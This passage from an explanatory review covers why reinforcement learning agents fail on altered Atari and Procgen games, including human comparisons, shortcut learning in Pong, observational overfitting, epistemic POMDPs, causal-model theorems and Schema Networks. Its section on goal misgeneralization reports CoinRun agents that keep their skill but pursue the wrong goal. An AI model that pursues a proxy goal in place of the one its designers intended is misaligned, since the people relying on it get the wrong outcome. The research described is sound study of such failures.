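People's scores may have improved partly through practice, because everyone played the original first and had practised for 25 to 30 minutes before starting the altered version. No comparison group played the original twice, so the effect of practice can't be separated from the effect of the alteration. Practice alone could explain the small gains in Breakout, Space Invaders and StarGunner, but it is a less convincing explanation for Freeway, where scores doubled, or for Kangaroo and River Raid, where they rose about fivefold. On six games (Asterix, Bowling, Freeway, Kangaroo, River Raid and Seaquest), the 95% confidence intervals for the two versions don't overlap. The Asterix gain partly reflects more generous scoring,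 since random play also earned over nine times as much with Obelix.

People could also learn while being tested. They had time for several games in fifteen minutes, so a participant who lost the first because of an unfamiliar feature could adjust in the second. The agents' networks stayed fixed. Unlike the agents' performance, therefore, much of the human performance wasn't zero-shot.

Most participants were also beginners with little skill to lose. They scored 8 in Breakout, compared with a published expert score of 30.5, and did slightly worse than random play in ordinary Boxing. The expert scores that Blüml and colleagues cite cover only the original games. A person who had played one fixed version of Space Invaders for 39 days might also come to rely on the shields' exact positions, and a study of beginners can't rule that out.

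These weaknesses make it hard to say how much better people are than agents at coping with change. They matter much less for the original purpose of the human test, which was to check that the altered games aren't harder. If a beginner can score 10 in Breakout with a red paddle, the colour hasn't made the game unplayable, so that can't be why PPO collapses.

### Easier for a person, but not always for a learner

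Some of the changes removed things the agents had been earning points from. In Seaquest, a submarine shoots enemies and rescues divers. When the enemies were removed, i-DQN and DQN lost most of their points and the other five agents scored zero. Human participants scored 12,192 on this version, presumably by rescuing divers. But they had read a page explaining the game's objective, scoring and controls before they started, while the agents had only the points to learn from.

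The Kangaroo result is similar. *HackAtari* says PPO fails when the monkeys or coconuts are removed because the agent never learned to reach the end of the level, having received no reward for doing so in training. This is a real defect, since rescuing the baby is the point of the game. But the agent lacks a skill that the altered game requires, whereas in Breakout with a red paddle, the agent has learned the right skill and fails to apply it.

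PPO also failed when it was trained on the easier version. In *HackAtari*, PPO trained for 10 million frames directly on Kangaroo without its dangers still scored 0, while people scored 12,200, up from 2,344 in the original game. PPO also scored 0 after training on Donkey Kong without barrels, while people scored 50,000, up from 7,320 with barrels. Removing the danger helps a player who already knows where to go, but random play earns nothing in either version, so a new agent may never find a first reward to learn from.

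The most convincing failures are therefore on versions that suit both people and newly trained agents. The 2024 experiments include several, though with as few as three people per game:

- **Pong with a lazy opponent:** PPO fell from 16.0 to −12.6 without further training, but scored 18.1 when trained on this version. People went from −13.7 to −12.2.
- **Freeway with cars of one colour:** PPO fell from 31.4 to 24.6, against 32.7 when trained on this version. People improved from 21.7 to 29.3.
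- **Space Invaders without shields:** PPO fell from 724 to 496, against 1,181 when trained on this version. People went from 640 to 726.

Neither the difficulty of the game nor a lack of reward can explain the drop in score in these cases, but the size of the drop varies a lot. The Pong agent's score collapsed, while the Freeway agent kept more than three-quarters of its score. Largely the same people made *HackAtari*, ran the 2025 study and repeated the tests on rebuilt games in 2026, so the agreement among the three isn't independent confirmation.

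### What people already know

People come to a video game with years of experience with objects, gravity and other games. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this knowledge helps by redrawing a game so that players could use less of it. In the original game, the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink enemy, picks up a key and opens a door. The redrawn versions had different graphics but the same layout, rules and shortest route to the door. A different group of 120 people played each version, without being told the goal.

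| What the graphics did | Average time to finish (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original graphics | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Turned objects into plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Gave objects misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Filled empty space with textures like those of ladders and platforms | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Did the same, and made every platform and ladder look different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
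| Hid the objects among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Hid all of this information at once | 20 | 40 |

People can do much worse when only the graphics change. Nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door in the original game, but only 42 of 120 did when the objects were plain blocks. Hiding where the objects were hurt performance more than hiding what they were. Dubey and colleagues concluded that the most valuable knowledge is that distinct things on the screen are worth investigating. The 20-minute average for the hardest version may be too low, since many people gave up before finishing and the team had to raise the pay to keep others going.

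A reinforcement learning agent showed almost the opposite pattern. The full game was too hard, so the team used a smaller one and an agent that earns extra reward for exploring. This agent needed about four million actions to solve the unaltered game, compared with about 3,000 for a person. Hiding what the objects were, where they were, or which surfaces could support the player made no significant difference to the agent. The only change that slowed it was making similar things look different, which nearly doubled the number of actions it needed. Dubey and colleagues suggest this is because the agent's image-processing network is built to respond in the same way to similar patterns wherever they appear. Their averages include only the training runs that succeeded, so they may hide a higher failure rate on some versions.

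This result doesn't contradict the failures in Atari, because the agent learned each version from scratch and had no old policy that new graphics could disrupt. The people were also new to the game, so the experiment measured how fast the agent and the people learned, while Blüml and colleagues measured how well existing skill carried over to a changed game.

The changes in the 2025 study mostly left people's everyday knowledge intact, and sometimes made it more useful. People can still recognize a red paddle as a paddle and see that a parked car isn't moving. If the researchers had replaced Freeway's cars with patches that blended into the road, people might have scored badly too. The study shows that agents lack something that lets people cope with these particular changes, and much of it may be knowledge that people had before they saw the game. *Human-level but not human-like*, by Dubey,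 Agrawal and colleagues, likewise suggests that agents with human-level scores don't use what they see in the way people do.

Such knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues placed a robot and a princess on the screen and hid rewards in the empty space around them. All 30 participants assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

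## Why do trained agents depend on details that should not matter?

Training rewards an agent for its actions, whatever it based them on. An agent that moves its paddle to the right place earns the same reward whether its network predicted where the ball would land or reacted to something else that happens to move with the ball, so the difference shows only when the game changes.

### Stored answers and rules

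A policy gives an action for each situation. The best action depends on the layout, the rewards, and the rules that describe what happens next, such as "a ball that meets a solid surface bounces off it." If the layout or the rewards change, the best action can change even when every rule stays the same.

In a made-up example, a version of Breakout has a wall in the middle and a field 160 pixels wide. The ball moves one pixel sideways and one pixel up or down at each step. It has just reached the paddle, 40 pixels from the left edge, and two bricks remain, worth one point each. If the agent sends the ball up to the right, it hits a brick after 100 steps. If the agent sends it up to the left, it bounces off the side of the field and hits the other brick after 120 steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a point is worth about 0.37 after 100 steps and 0.30 after 120, so the right-hand shot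 is better. A trained value network stores something like these two numbers.

Adding a wall 50 pixels above the paddle, stretching from 60 to 100 pixels across, changes which shot is best, although the ball bounces exactly as before. The right-hand shot is 90 pixels across at that height, so it hits the wall and comes down without scoring. The left-hand shot is only 10 pixels across at that height, so it passes the wall and still hits its brick, making it the better choice. An agent with only the stored values keeps shooting right, but one that learned about bouncing from the sides of the field can apply the rule to the new wall and work out both shots. This works only if the rule is general enough. A rule tied to absolute screen positions, such as "the ball turns back 160 pixels from the left edge", doesn't cover the new wall.

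This doesn't explain why agents fail after changes that don't affect the best actions, such as recolouring a paddle. Filling in one segment of Amidar's board hardly changes the best actions either. The enemies in Witty and colleagues' version follow a fixed timetable, so the agent could have repeated its usual route and lost little more than the reward for that segment. Its score collapsed because it failed to follow that route, even though it had already learned it.

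### Reading the ball's height from the opponent

In Pong, the computer-controlled paddle moves down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that trained agents rely on this. When the researchers hid the opponent but let it play as usual, the agents failed to catch the ball, although it was still visible. The agents had learned a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the right action in training but is not what makes that action right.

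The lazy opponent breaks the same link between the opponent's paddle and the ball, because it stops moving after its shot. Suppose it stops at a height of 60 pixels and the ball reaches the agent's side at 110. An agent that follows the ball moves its paddle to 110, while one that copies the opponent stops at 60 and misses. In ordinary Pong the opponent would also have moved towards 110, so both habits earn about the same reward and training does little to favour following the ball. The opponent's paddle is also much bigger than the ball, which may make it easier for a network to detect.

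The same team built an agent whose decision steps people can read. It lists the objects on the screen, calculates relations between them, such as distances, and uses those relations to choose an action. A person can delete any relation, and deleting those that involve the opponent's position corrected the fault, which is good evidence that the opponent was the cause. Blüml and colleagues report that agents given symbols instead of pixels learn the shortcut too, so poor image processing can't be the whole explanation.

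Researchers often check what an agent relies on with importance maps, also called saliency maps, which mark the parts of the screen that most affect the network's output. One common method calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. In Pong, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. The opponent's paddle raised no suspicion, because a good player might watch the opponent in order to aim past it. But the maps don't show how the network uses what they highlight. An agent could infer the ball's height from the opponent's paddle and use the ball only to time its move, and the map would still highlight all three objects.

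Saliency maps are more useful when the agent relies on something no player needs. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog, with rewards for moving right. The maps highlighted the timer in the corner of the screen, which changes as the agent advances. The researchers confirmed the problem by changing what the agent saw. An agent that saw only the scoreboard and timer still reached the training target of 5,000 points. Covering them during training raised the average score on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between runs was 40.

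Researchers can't identify a shortcut from a fall in score alone. In Pong, the researchers changed only the opponent and could repair the agent by removing the cue. Similar evidence is missing for the Space Invaders agent that lost most of its points when the shields moved by one pixel. It may have used the shields to judge its position, but the scores aren't enough to confirm this.

### Many policies with the same training score

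When an agent trains on one level or a few, many policies can tie for the best score. Song and colleagues study one result of this, observational overfitting, in which the agent comes to depend on parts of the picture that have nothing to do with the underlying game. They describe what the agent sees as

observation = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

Here s is the true state of the game. The function f shows what matters, such as the player and the enemies, in the same way on every level. The function g shows the scenery, which also changes with the state, but in a way that depends on the level, θ. The function h combines the two into one picture.

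A simple case shows how the tie arises. Suppose the best action is equal to s, f shows s, and on the training level the scenery also shows s. Consider policies of the form

action = αf + (1 − α)g

Every value of α gives a perfect policy in training. On a new level where the scenery moves the opposite way, g = −s, and the action becomes (2α − 1)s. If α is 1, the policy ignores the scenery and is still perfect. If α is 0.5, the agent does nothing, and if α is 0, it does the opposite of what it should. Gradient training that starts with both weights at zero ends at α = 0.5, because the two signals are identical in training and their weights receive identical updates.

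Song and colleagues proved that in a similar one-step control problem, gradient descent can't remove a policy's initial dependence on scenery. In simulations of a longer control task, the generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs. Networks with more or wider layers had smaller gaps, so network size also affects which of the equally scoring policies training finds.

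The team found the same kind of tie in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps through computer-generated levels to reach a coin worth 10 points. They trained 16 network designs on 100 levels. Thirteen of them scored 10.0 on those levels, so nobody could have used the training scores to predict which of the thirteen would do best on new levels, where they scored from 3.0 to 6.5. The new levels also had different layouts, so scenery may explain only part of the drop.

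The background shapes that made Gamrian and Goldberg's Breakout agent fail were absent from training, so the agent can't have used them as a cue. In the simple example above, if an input is always zero in training, its weight gets no updates and keeps its random starting value. When that input first becomes active, it shifts the action by an arbitrary amount. Image networks behave less simply because they share weights across the screen, but training on a single background doesn't teach them to ignore new shapes either.

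### How a visible game can be partly unknown

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that a shortage of training levels also changes which strategy is best. They imagine a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the window of every enclosure, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can follow a map. The robot learns to read every training map perfectly, so it comes to rely on maps. If it then reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it would have done better to look through the windows.

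The map shows exactly where the otters are, so nothing is hidden in the usual sense. But the robot doesn't know how to read every new map, so it is still partly uncertain where the otters are. This can happen even when the zoos satisfy Irpan and Song's rule that one policy should be best on every version. Reading the map correctly is the best policy in every zoo, but the robot can't learn to read all maps from a few training zoos.

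To make this precise, let D be everything the agent experienced in training. Many possible games, M, are consistent with D, each with some probability. The expected test score of a policy π is its average score over those games:

J(π) = E[J_M(π)], with M drawn from P(M | D)

The agent doesn't know which M it is in, so finding the best policy is a partially observable problem even if every M is fully observable. Ghosh and colleagues call this problem an epistemic POMDP because the uncertainty comes from the agent's limited knowledge.

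One of their proofs uses two possible games. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose there is a 90% chance that the agent is in a game where each button press earns 1 point, and a 10% chance that it is in one where each press loses 19 points. Waiting earns nothing, and an episode lasts 20 steps.

| Policy | Expected score over 20 steps |
|---|---|
| Always press | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 380 = −20 |
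| Press or wait at random | −10 |
| Always wait | 0 |
| Press once, and continue only if it earned a point | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 19 = 16.1 |

Always pressing is the best policy in the game that is 90% likely, but on average it does worse than acting at random. The best policy in the table uses its first result to identify the game. An agent trained only on the likelier game would gain nothing from learning this check.

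Ghosh and colleagues trained DQN to name the item of clothing in a picture. The agent lost a point for each wrong guess and then guessed again at the same picture, up to 20 times. When DQN got a new picture wrong, it repeated that answer at every step. Another agent, which tried its next most likely answer after each wrong guess, did just as well in training and better on new pictures. The Amidar agents that stood still on altered boards may have been stuck in a similar way.

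The team also tested a remedy on four games from Procgen, the collection of computer-generated games that includes CoinRun. They trained four policies on overlapping samples of 200 levels, penalised them for disagreeing, and combined them into one. This agent outscored PPO on new levels in three games and matched it in the fourth. In Maze, a group of policies trained without the penalty gained less.

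This argument applies best when the new levels come from the same source as the training levels. Calculating the best policy requires a probability for each possible game, and nothing in ordinary Breakout indicates how likely a red paddle or an extra wall is.

### Keeping the skill but pursuing the wrong goal

Sometimes an agent keeps playing skilfully after a change but heads for the wrong place. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a PPO agent on widely varied CoinRun levels in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. Only the coin had earned a reward in training, but going right had led to it as reliably as seeking it out.

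Counting collected coins can hide this failure, because an agent may pick up the coin in passing. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, a similar agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent, used to estimate how often an agent picks up the coin in passing, collected it in 55.50%.

Langosco and colleagues also found that the agent's critic, which estimates future reward, had learned to value the wall at the end of a level, while its policy, which chooses actions, had learned to go right. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall passable, the estimates peaked just before it, but the agent carried on through it all 114 times it got there.

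To tell whether an agent is pursuing the wrong goal or has lost its skill, the team compares how probable its path would be if it were trying to reach some goal with how probable it would be under a fixed policy with no goal. If the goal-directed explanation makes the path more probable but the reward is low, they call it goal misgeneralisation. In a small grid world, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old position was goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for the path of a policy that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games.

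It isn't always clear which goal is the wrong one. In a maze game, the team trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The target in training was always both yellow and a line, so the rewards give no basis for calling either choice wrong.

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins throughout the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere. The problem was harder to fix in the maze. When Langosco and colleagues placed a piece of cheese at random within one corner, the agent relied on the cheese's usual location unless that region was quite large. Training on more levels doesn't help if the same behavior achieves both goals in all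 of them.

Learning how the game works wouldn't fix this either. An agent with a perfect model of running and jumping would still run past the coin if it had learned that the reward comes from reaching the right-hand wall.

### What a robust agent must have learned

These failures suggest that agents need to learn what causes what. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a version of this claim. It shows that an agent that copes with a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A causal model is a graph with arrows from causes to effects, plus the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. It predicts what happens when someone forces a variable to change. In Pong, the arrow runs from the ball's height to the height of the opponent's paddle, so holding the paddle still doesn't move the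 ball.

The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The agent makes a decision that affects its payoff but not the environmental variables that also determine the payoff.
- The best decision depends on the environment, so some changes call for a different choice.
- The agent copes with every "local" change, which alters one variable without reference to the others, and with every random mixture of such changes. Examples include fixing a variable at one value or shifting an object by a set distance.
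- The agent knows which change has taken place.
- Its regret, the gap between its expected payoff and that of the best policy, is never more than δ.

Under these assumptions, the agent's policies contain enough information to reconstruct a causal model of everything that influences the payoff. The reconstruction is exact when δ is zero, and for small δ the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to δ. The result holds for "almost all" problems, with exceptions where the probabilities are tuned so precisely that a variable never affects the expected payoff.

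The proof finds the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose the agent must guess whether a ball will land on the left or the right, and the ball normally lands on the left with probability p. An experimenter forces it to the right with probability q and otherwise leaves it alone. The ball then lands on the left with probability (1 − q)p, and the best guess switches from left to right when this equals one half. If a perfect agent switches at q = 0.375, then p = 0.5 ÷ 0.625 = 0.8. The agent couldn't have switched at the right point without information about p. The full proof repeats this test with many mixtures of changes to recover the rest of the graph.

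The first assumption rules out ordinary video games, where actions change what happens next. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, including in partially observable problems. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows the change, but it still covers agents that succeed without being told, because knowing the change only makes the task easier.

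The theorem applies to every architecture, so it can't show that one is better than another. An image network and a list of explicit rules would both have to contain the same causal information to be fully robust. The theorem doesn't show that the network stores this information as a graph, that it plans, or that training on rewards will produce a causal model. Richens and Everitt note that an agent can't learn the model if its training data don't contain enough information to identify it.

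An agent that fails when a game changes may still have causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt show that an accurate causal model is enough to work out good policies for changes the agent knows about, but an agent might have such a model and not use it, or fail to notice that something has changed. An agent that copes with only a few changes, such as new colours, may need to know only part of the causal model.

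A related theorem covers model-free agents that can reach a wide range of goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider goals made up of as many as n steps, which the agent achieves at no less than 1 − δ times the best possible success rate. Its policy then reveals each transition probability, P, with an error of no more than

√[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

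If P is 0.5, the agent is perfect and n is 51, the error is at most 0.1. Agents that only aim for immediate results need not contain a world model. An agent trained only to score highly in Breakout hasn't shown that it can reach this range of goals, so we can't tell from the theorem whether it has one.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves similar results for agents that do well on average across a set of tests, even if they do badly on some. Nayebi also points out that no such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its tests never probe. In ordinary Pong, an agent can score well without distinguishing the ball's height from the opponent's.

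## How does a Schema Network represent a game, learn its rules and plan?

A Schema Network learns to predict what each object on the screen will do next, and the agent works out its actions from those predictions as it plays, so there is no policy to train. The network also predicts points. It keeps a rule only if the rule's predictions come true, so learning does not reward moving the paddle to the right place for the wrong reason. In tests by Kansky and colleagues, this agent outscored A3C on every altered version of Breakout they tried. The design draws on two older systems that had already solved parts of the problem.

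### Schemas before Schema Networks

Kansky and colleagues took the word "schema" from *Made-up minds* (Drescher, 1991), a book about a learning program based on Jean Piaget's theory of how infants develop. The program controlled a simulated robot with a hand and an eye on a 7-by-7 grid. It could take ten actions, such as closing the hand, and received about 140 on-or-off signals, such as "something is touching the left side of the hand". Each of Drescher's schemas had a context, an action and a result, and predicted that taking the action in that context would produce the result.

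*A Constructivist Approach to Artificial Intelligence Reexamined* (Ramstad, 1993) rebuilt the program and explained how it learned. The program began with one empty schema for each action, then checked which signals came on more often after that action than at other times. "Holding something" came on more often after the hand closed, so the program added a schema that predicted this. The new schema often failed because there was usually nothing to grasp. The program then looked for signals that made success more likely, found "touching on the left", and added a more reliable schema with that signal as its context.

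Such a schema predicts what would happen if the robot closed its hand, but doesn't instruct it to. To reach a goal, the program chained schemas so that the result of one supplied the context of the next. Like that program, the Schema Network keeps predictions separate from decisions.

Drescher's signals each stood for a particular place, such as one of the hand's nine positions, so a schema for moving the hand right from the centre didn't cover moving it right from anywhere else. Diuk, Cohen and Littman avoided this in *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2008) by writing rules about relations between objects. In their object-oriented MDP, every object belongs to a class, and all objects in a class have the same attributes and follow the same rules. A relation is a yes-or-no fact about two objects, such as whether a wall is directly north of a taxi. A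 rule pairs a condition with an effect.

Their main example was Taxi, a standard test problem in which a taxi carries a passenger around a grid. One rule is that the action North adds 1 to the taxi's y coordinate if no wall touches the taxi to the north. The same rule applies to every square and every wall. Their learning algorithm, DOORMAX, finds the condition for an effect by comparing the situations in which the effect occurred and dropping whatever differed between them. If the taxi has moved east both with and without a wall to its west, DOORMAX drops the western wall from the condition for moving east.

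DOORMAX took 529 steps to learn the best routes on a 5-by-5 grid and 821 on a 10-by-10 grid, while an algorithm that learned from coordinates took 1,676 and 19,866. But the researchers had to choose the relations by hand, and for the Atari game Pitfall they added diagonal ones to describe getting on and off ladders. In *Zero-Shot Transfer with Deictic Object-Oriented Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, Marom and Rosman (2018) later proposed a framework that can solve a broader range of tasks.

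DOORMAX also assumes that each effect of an action has only one condition. Suppose a ball turns downwards when it hits a brick or the ceiling. The brick is missing in one case and the ceiling in the other, so the algorithm drops both conditions and learns a rule that applies everywhere. Kansky and colleagues solve this by allowing any number of rules for the same effect. They also write that researchers had not traditionally learned the transition rules in object-oriented MDPs, but DOORMAX does learn them.

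### Entities, attributes and templates

A Schema Network receives each frame as a list of entities. An entity can be a whole object, an edge, a surface or a single pixel. All entities have the same set of attributes, and each attribute is a binary variable, equal to 1 if the entity has that property and 0 if it doesn't. For a quantity with many possible values, such as position, the network uses one binary variable for each value.

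In the Breakout experiments, every pixel of every object was an entity with 53 attributes, only one of which was on. Of the 53, 21 stood for parts of a brick, 30 for parts of the paddle, one for walls and one for the ball. The input didn't indicate which attributes mattered, so the network had to learn, for example, that the ball bounces the same way off different parts of a brick.

An ungrounded schema is a template that leaves the place and time blank, such as "if the ball is at some position and a brick is directly above it, a reward arrives at the next step". Filling in the blanks gives a grounded schema, for example "if the ball is at column 40, row 60 at step 7 and a brick is directly above it, a reward arrives at step 8". The full network contains every grounded copy of every template over a chosen period, and links two copies wherever the result of one is a condition of the other.

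If the ball could be in 1,000 places and the network covers 50 steps, this template produces 50,000 grounded schemas, but the agent learns the template only once. When someone adds a wall to the screen, the network makes new copies of the template for bouncing off walls, and the agent can predict the new bounces without further training.

### Combining the rules into a model of the game

A schema is active only if all its preconditions hold, so it joins them with AND. Several schemas can predict the same attribute, and any one of them is enough to turn it on, so the network joins schemas with OR. Kansky and colleagues define both operations for probabilities:

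AND(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ = 1) × … × P(vₙ = 1)

OR(v₁, …, vₙ) = 1 − [1 − P(v₁ = 1)] × … × [1 − P(vₙ = 1)]

Suppose the ball has a 0.9 chance of being in the right place and the brick has a 0.5 chance of still standing. A schema that needs both is active with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If a second schema predicts the same reward with probability 0.2, the reward's probability is 1 − 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.56. When every probability is 0 or 1, as in the Breakout experiments, the formulas reduce to ordinary logic.

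Schemas only turn attributes on, which causes a problem with position. If no schema moves the paddle, nothing predicts where it will be next, so it would disappear. If a schema moves the paddle one column to the left, something has to turn off the old position. The self-transition variable does both jobs. For entity i at position j, it is

Λᵢⱼ = AND(sᵢⱼ, not φ¹, …, not φᵏ)

Here sᵢⱼ is 1 if the entity is at that position now, and φ¹ to φᵏ are the schemas that would move it from there. If the paddle is in column 40 and the agent does nothing, none of these schemas is active, so Λ is 1 and the paddle stays. If the agent moves left, the schema for moving left activates column 39 and sets Λ for column 40 to 0. The designers built in the principle that things stay where they are unless something moves them.

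An attribute is on at the next step if any schema predicts it or if its self-transition is active:

Tᵢⱼ = OR(φ^k₁, …, φ^k_Q, Λᵢⱼ)

The schemas in this formula are the ones that predict attribute j of entity i. The transition function for the whole game multiplies these terms over all N entities and M attributes:

T(s′|s, a) = ∏ᵢ ∏ⱼ Tᵢⱼ(s′ᵢⱼ|s, a)

Under this factorisation, each attribute's next value depends on the current state and action but not on the next value of any other attribute, so the learner can treat each attribute as a separate problem. This works less well when the game is random. If a ball bounces left or right with equal probability, each of the two positions gets a probability of 0.5, and these probabilities are multiplied as if the positions were independent. A quarter of the predicted futures then contain a ball in both positions, and another quarter contain no ball.

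Vicarious' post about the same system, *General Game Playing With Schema Networks* (2017), reports adding schemas that create and delete entities so that the network could handle objects that appear and vanish, such as the bullets in Space Invaders. *Delta Schema Network in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gorodetskiy, Shlychkova and Panov, 2020) presents a separate version with a similar idea. It uses one set of schemas to predict which attributes will turn on and another to predict which will turn off, and leaves all other attributes unchanged.

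### Learning rules that give no false alarms

As the agent plays, it records each entity and its surroundings as a row of zeros and ones, x, which lists the attributes of the entity and of every position within a fixed distance. Empty positions get zeros, according to a draft by Kansky and colleagues. A 3-by-3 neighbourhood with 53 attributes per position would give 477 features, plus more for the action. The label, y, is 1 if the attribute to be predicted was on at the next step. The agent chooses its actions by planning with the schemas it has learned so far, apart from an occasional random move.

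A schema, w, is also a row of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each feature it requires. It fires on record x when

(1 − x)·w = 0

Subtracting x from 1 swaps its zeros and ones, so 1 − x marks the absent features. Multiplying this by w and summing the results gives the number of required features that are absent, and the schema fires when that number is zero.

In a made-up example with four features (ball here, brick above, paddle below, action left), the reward schema w = (1, 1, 0, 0) requires a ball here and a brick above it. If x = (1, 1, 0, 0), then 1 − x = (0, 0, 1, 1). The count of missing required features is 0, so the schema predicts a reward. If x = (1, 0, 1, 1), then 1 − x = (0, 1, 0, 0). The brick is missing, so the count is 1 and the schema doesn't predict a reward.

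Nothing in w refers to a place on the screen, so the schema still holds after someone raises the paddle or rearranges the bricks. This independence is built in rather than learned. The records describe only what is near each entity, and the learner pools them from the whole screen, so it cannot form a rule about column 40. Gorodetskiy and colleagues point out that applying schemas this way is equivalent to sliding a small filter across an image, as convolutional neural networks do. The agents that failed in earlier tests also used convolutional networks, but the later layers of such a network can combine the filtered image in ways that depend on absolute position.

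#### What counts as a good set of rules

Let W be the whole set of schemas, and let f_W(x) be 1 if any of them fires on x. The ideal set minimises

(1/D) Σ |yₙ − f_W(xₙ)| + C × (number of ones in W)

D is the number of records, so the first term is the fraction of wrong predictions. The second is a penalty on size, and C sets how much each extra condition costs. Suppose the agent has five records:

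| Record | Ball here | Brick above | Paddle below | Action left | Reward next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With C = 0.01, the objective ranks some possible schemas as follows, with lower totals better:

| Conditions for reward | Wrong predictions | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
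| No schema | 2 of 5 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Ball here | 2 of 5 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Brick above | 1 of 5 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Ball here, brick above | 0 of 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Ball here, brick above, action left | 1 of 5 | 0.03 | 0.23 |

If C were very large, having no schema would minimize the objective. With C set to zero, the objective would give no reason to remove conditions that happen to make no difference in the data.

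#### The greedy search

With 477 features there are more than 10¹⁴³ possible schemas, and the learner has to find a good set of them. Minimising the objective exactly is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for large problems. Kansky and colleagues add one schema at a time instead:

1. Pick a record with y = 1 that the existing schemas fail to predict.
2. Look for a schema that fires on this record and on no record with y = 0. Among the schemas that qualify, choose the one with the fewest missing features in total across the other unpredicted records with y = 1.
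3. Find all the records with y = 1 on which the new schema fires. Remove as many of its conditions as possible without losing any of these records or causing a false alarm.
4. Add the schema to the set, put aside the records it predicts, and start again. Stop when the set reaches a fixed maximum size.

In symbols, step 2 minimises the sum of (1 − xₙ)·w over the unpredicted records with y = 1. It requires (1 − x)·w to be 0 on the chosen record and at least 1 on every record with y = 0. The paper prints the last condition as "greater than 1", which appears to be a mistake, since one missing feature is enough to stop a schema from firing.

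These expressions are all linear in w, so if each entry of w can take any value between 0 and 1, instead of only 0 or 1, the learner can use linear programming, a fast standard method for minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. Kansky and colleagues found that most entries came out as 0 or 1 anyway. If any don't, the learner runs a slower search for a binary answer, using only the features with nonzero entries.

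Suppose the search on the five records begins with record 2. The schema must predict the reward there, so it can't require a paddle below. Record 3 had no reward, and the only feature missing from it is a brick above, so the schema must require one. To avoid wrongly predicting a reward in record 4, the schema must also require either "ball here" or "action left". Requiring "action left" would miss the reward in record 1, so the search chooses "ball here" and arrives at (1, 1, 0, 0).

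Without record 1, the two choices would tie, and the learner might conclude that moving left under a brick earns a point. Gorodetskiy and colleagues found similar errors in their own version, where some schemas required an action unrelated to the effect. The error resembles the shortcut in Pong, where agents learned to follow the opponent's paddle. But a Schema Network can correct its mistake more easily, because it needs only one record in which the agent moves left under a brick and earns nothing. Gorodetskiy and colleagues' learner checks its schemas against new observations and deletes any that predict an effect that doesn't happen. The Pong agents could play thousands of games without losing a point because of their shortcut.

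The published formulas can't represent the ball's direction or test for empty space, and Breakout needs both. Each record covers only one earlier frame, and none of the 53 labels gives the ball's direction, so a schema can't distinguish a rising ball from a falling one. The firing rule tests only for features that are present, so it can't express Vicarious's own example of a schema, in which the paddle moves left if the space to its left is empty. Gorodetskiy and colleagues deal with both problems by giving each schema two successive frames and adding an attribute that is on when a position is empty.

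### Planning backwards from a reward

To plan, the agent extends the network T steps into the future. It then searches in two passes for a set of future actions and object states that is consistent with all the schemas and leads to a reward.

#### The forward pass

The planner starts from the current frame and marks everything that any schema could turn on at step 1 under any action. It uses those results to find what could happen at step 2, and continues to the end of the window. Kansky and colleagues do this with max-product belief propagation, a general method for passing messages along the links of a graph. Because every schema is either true or false, each message means either "possible" or "impossible". The result is a list of rewards that may be reachable and the step at which each would arrive.

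The list can include impossible events because the forward pass doesn't check whether two possible events can happen together. Suppose two balls will reach the paddle's height at step 20, one on each side of the screen. The paddle can get to either side in time, so the planner marks both "paddle on the left at step 20" and "paddle on the right at step 20" as possible. It then marks anything that requires both, such as saving both balls, as possible too.

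This happens in Gorodetskiy and colleagues' forward pass because it calculates what could appear as if the agent took every available action at once, and what could disappear as if the agent did nothing.

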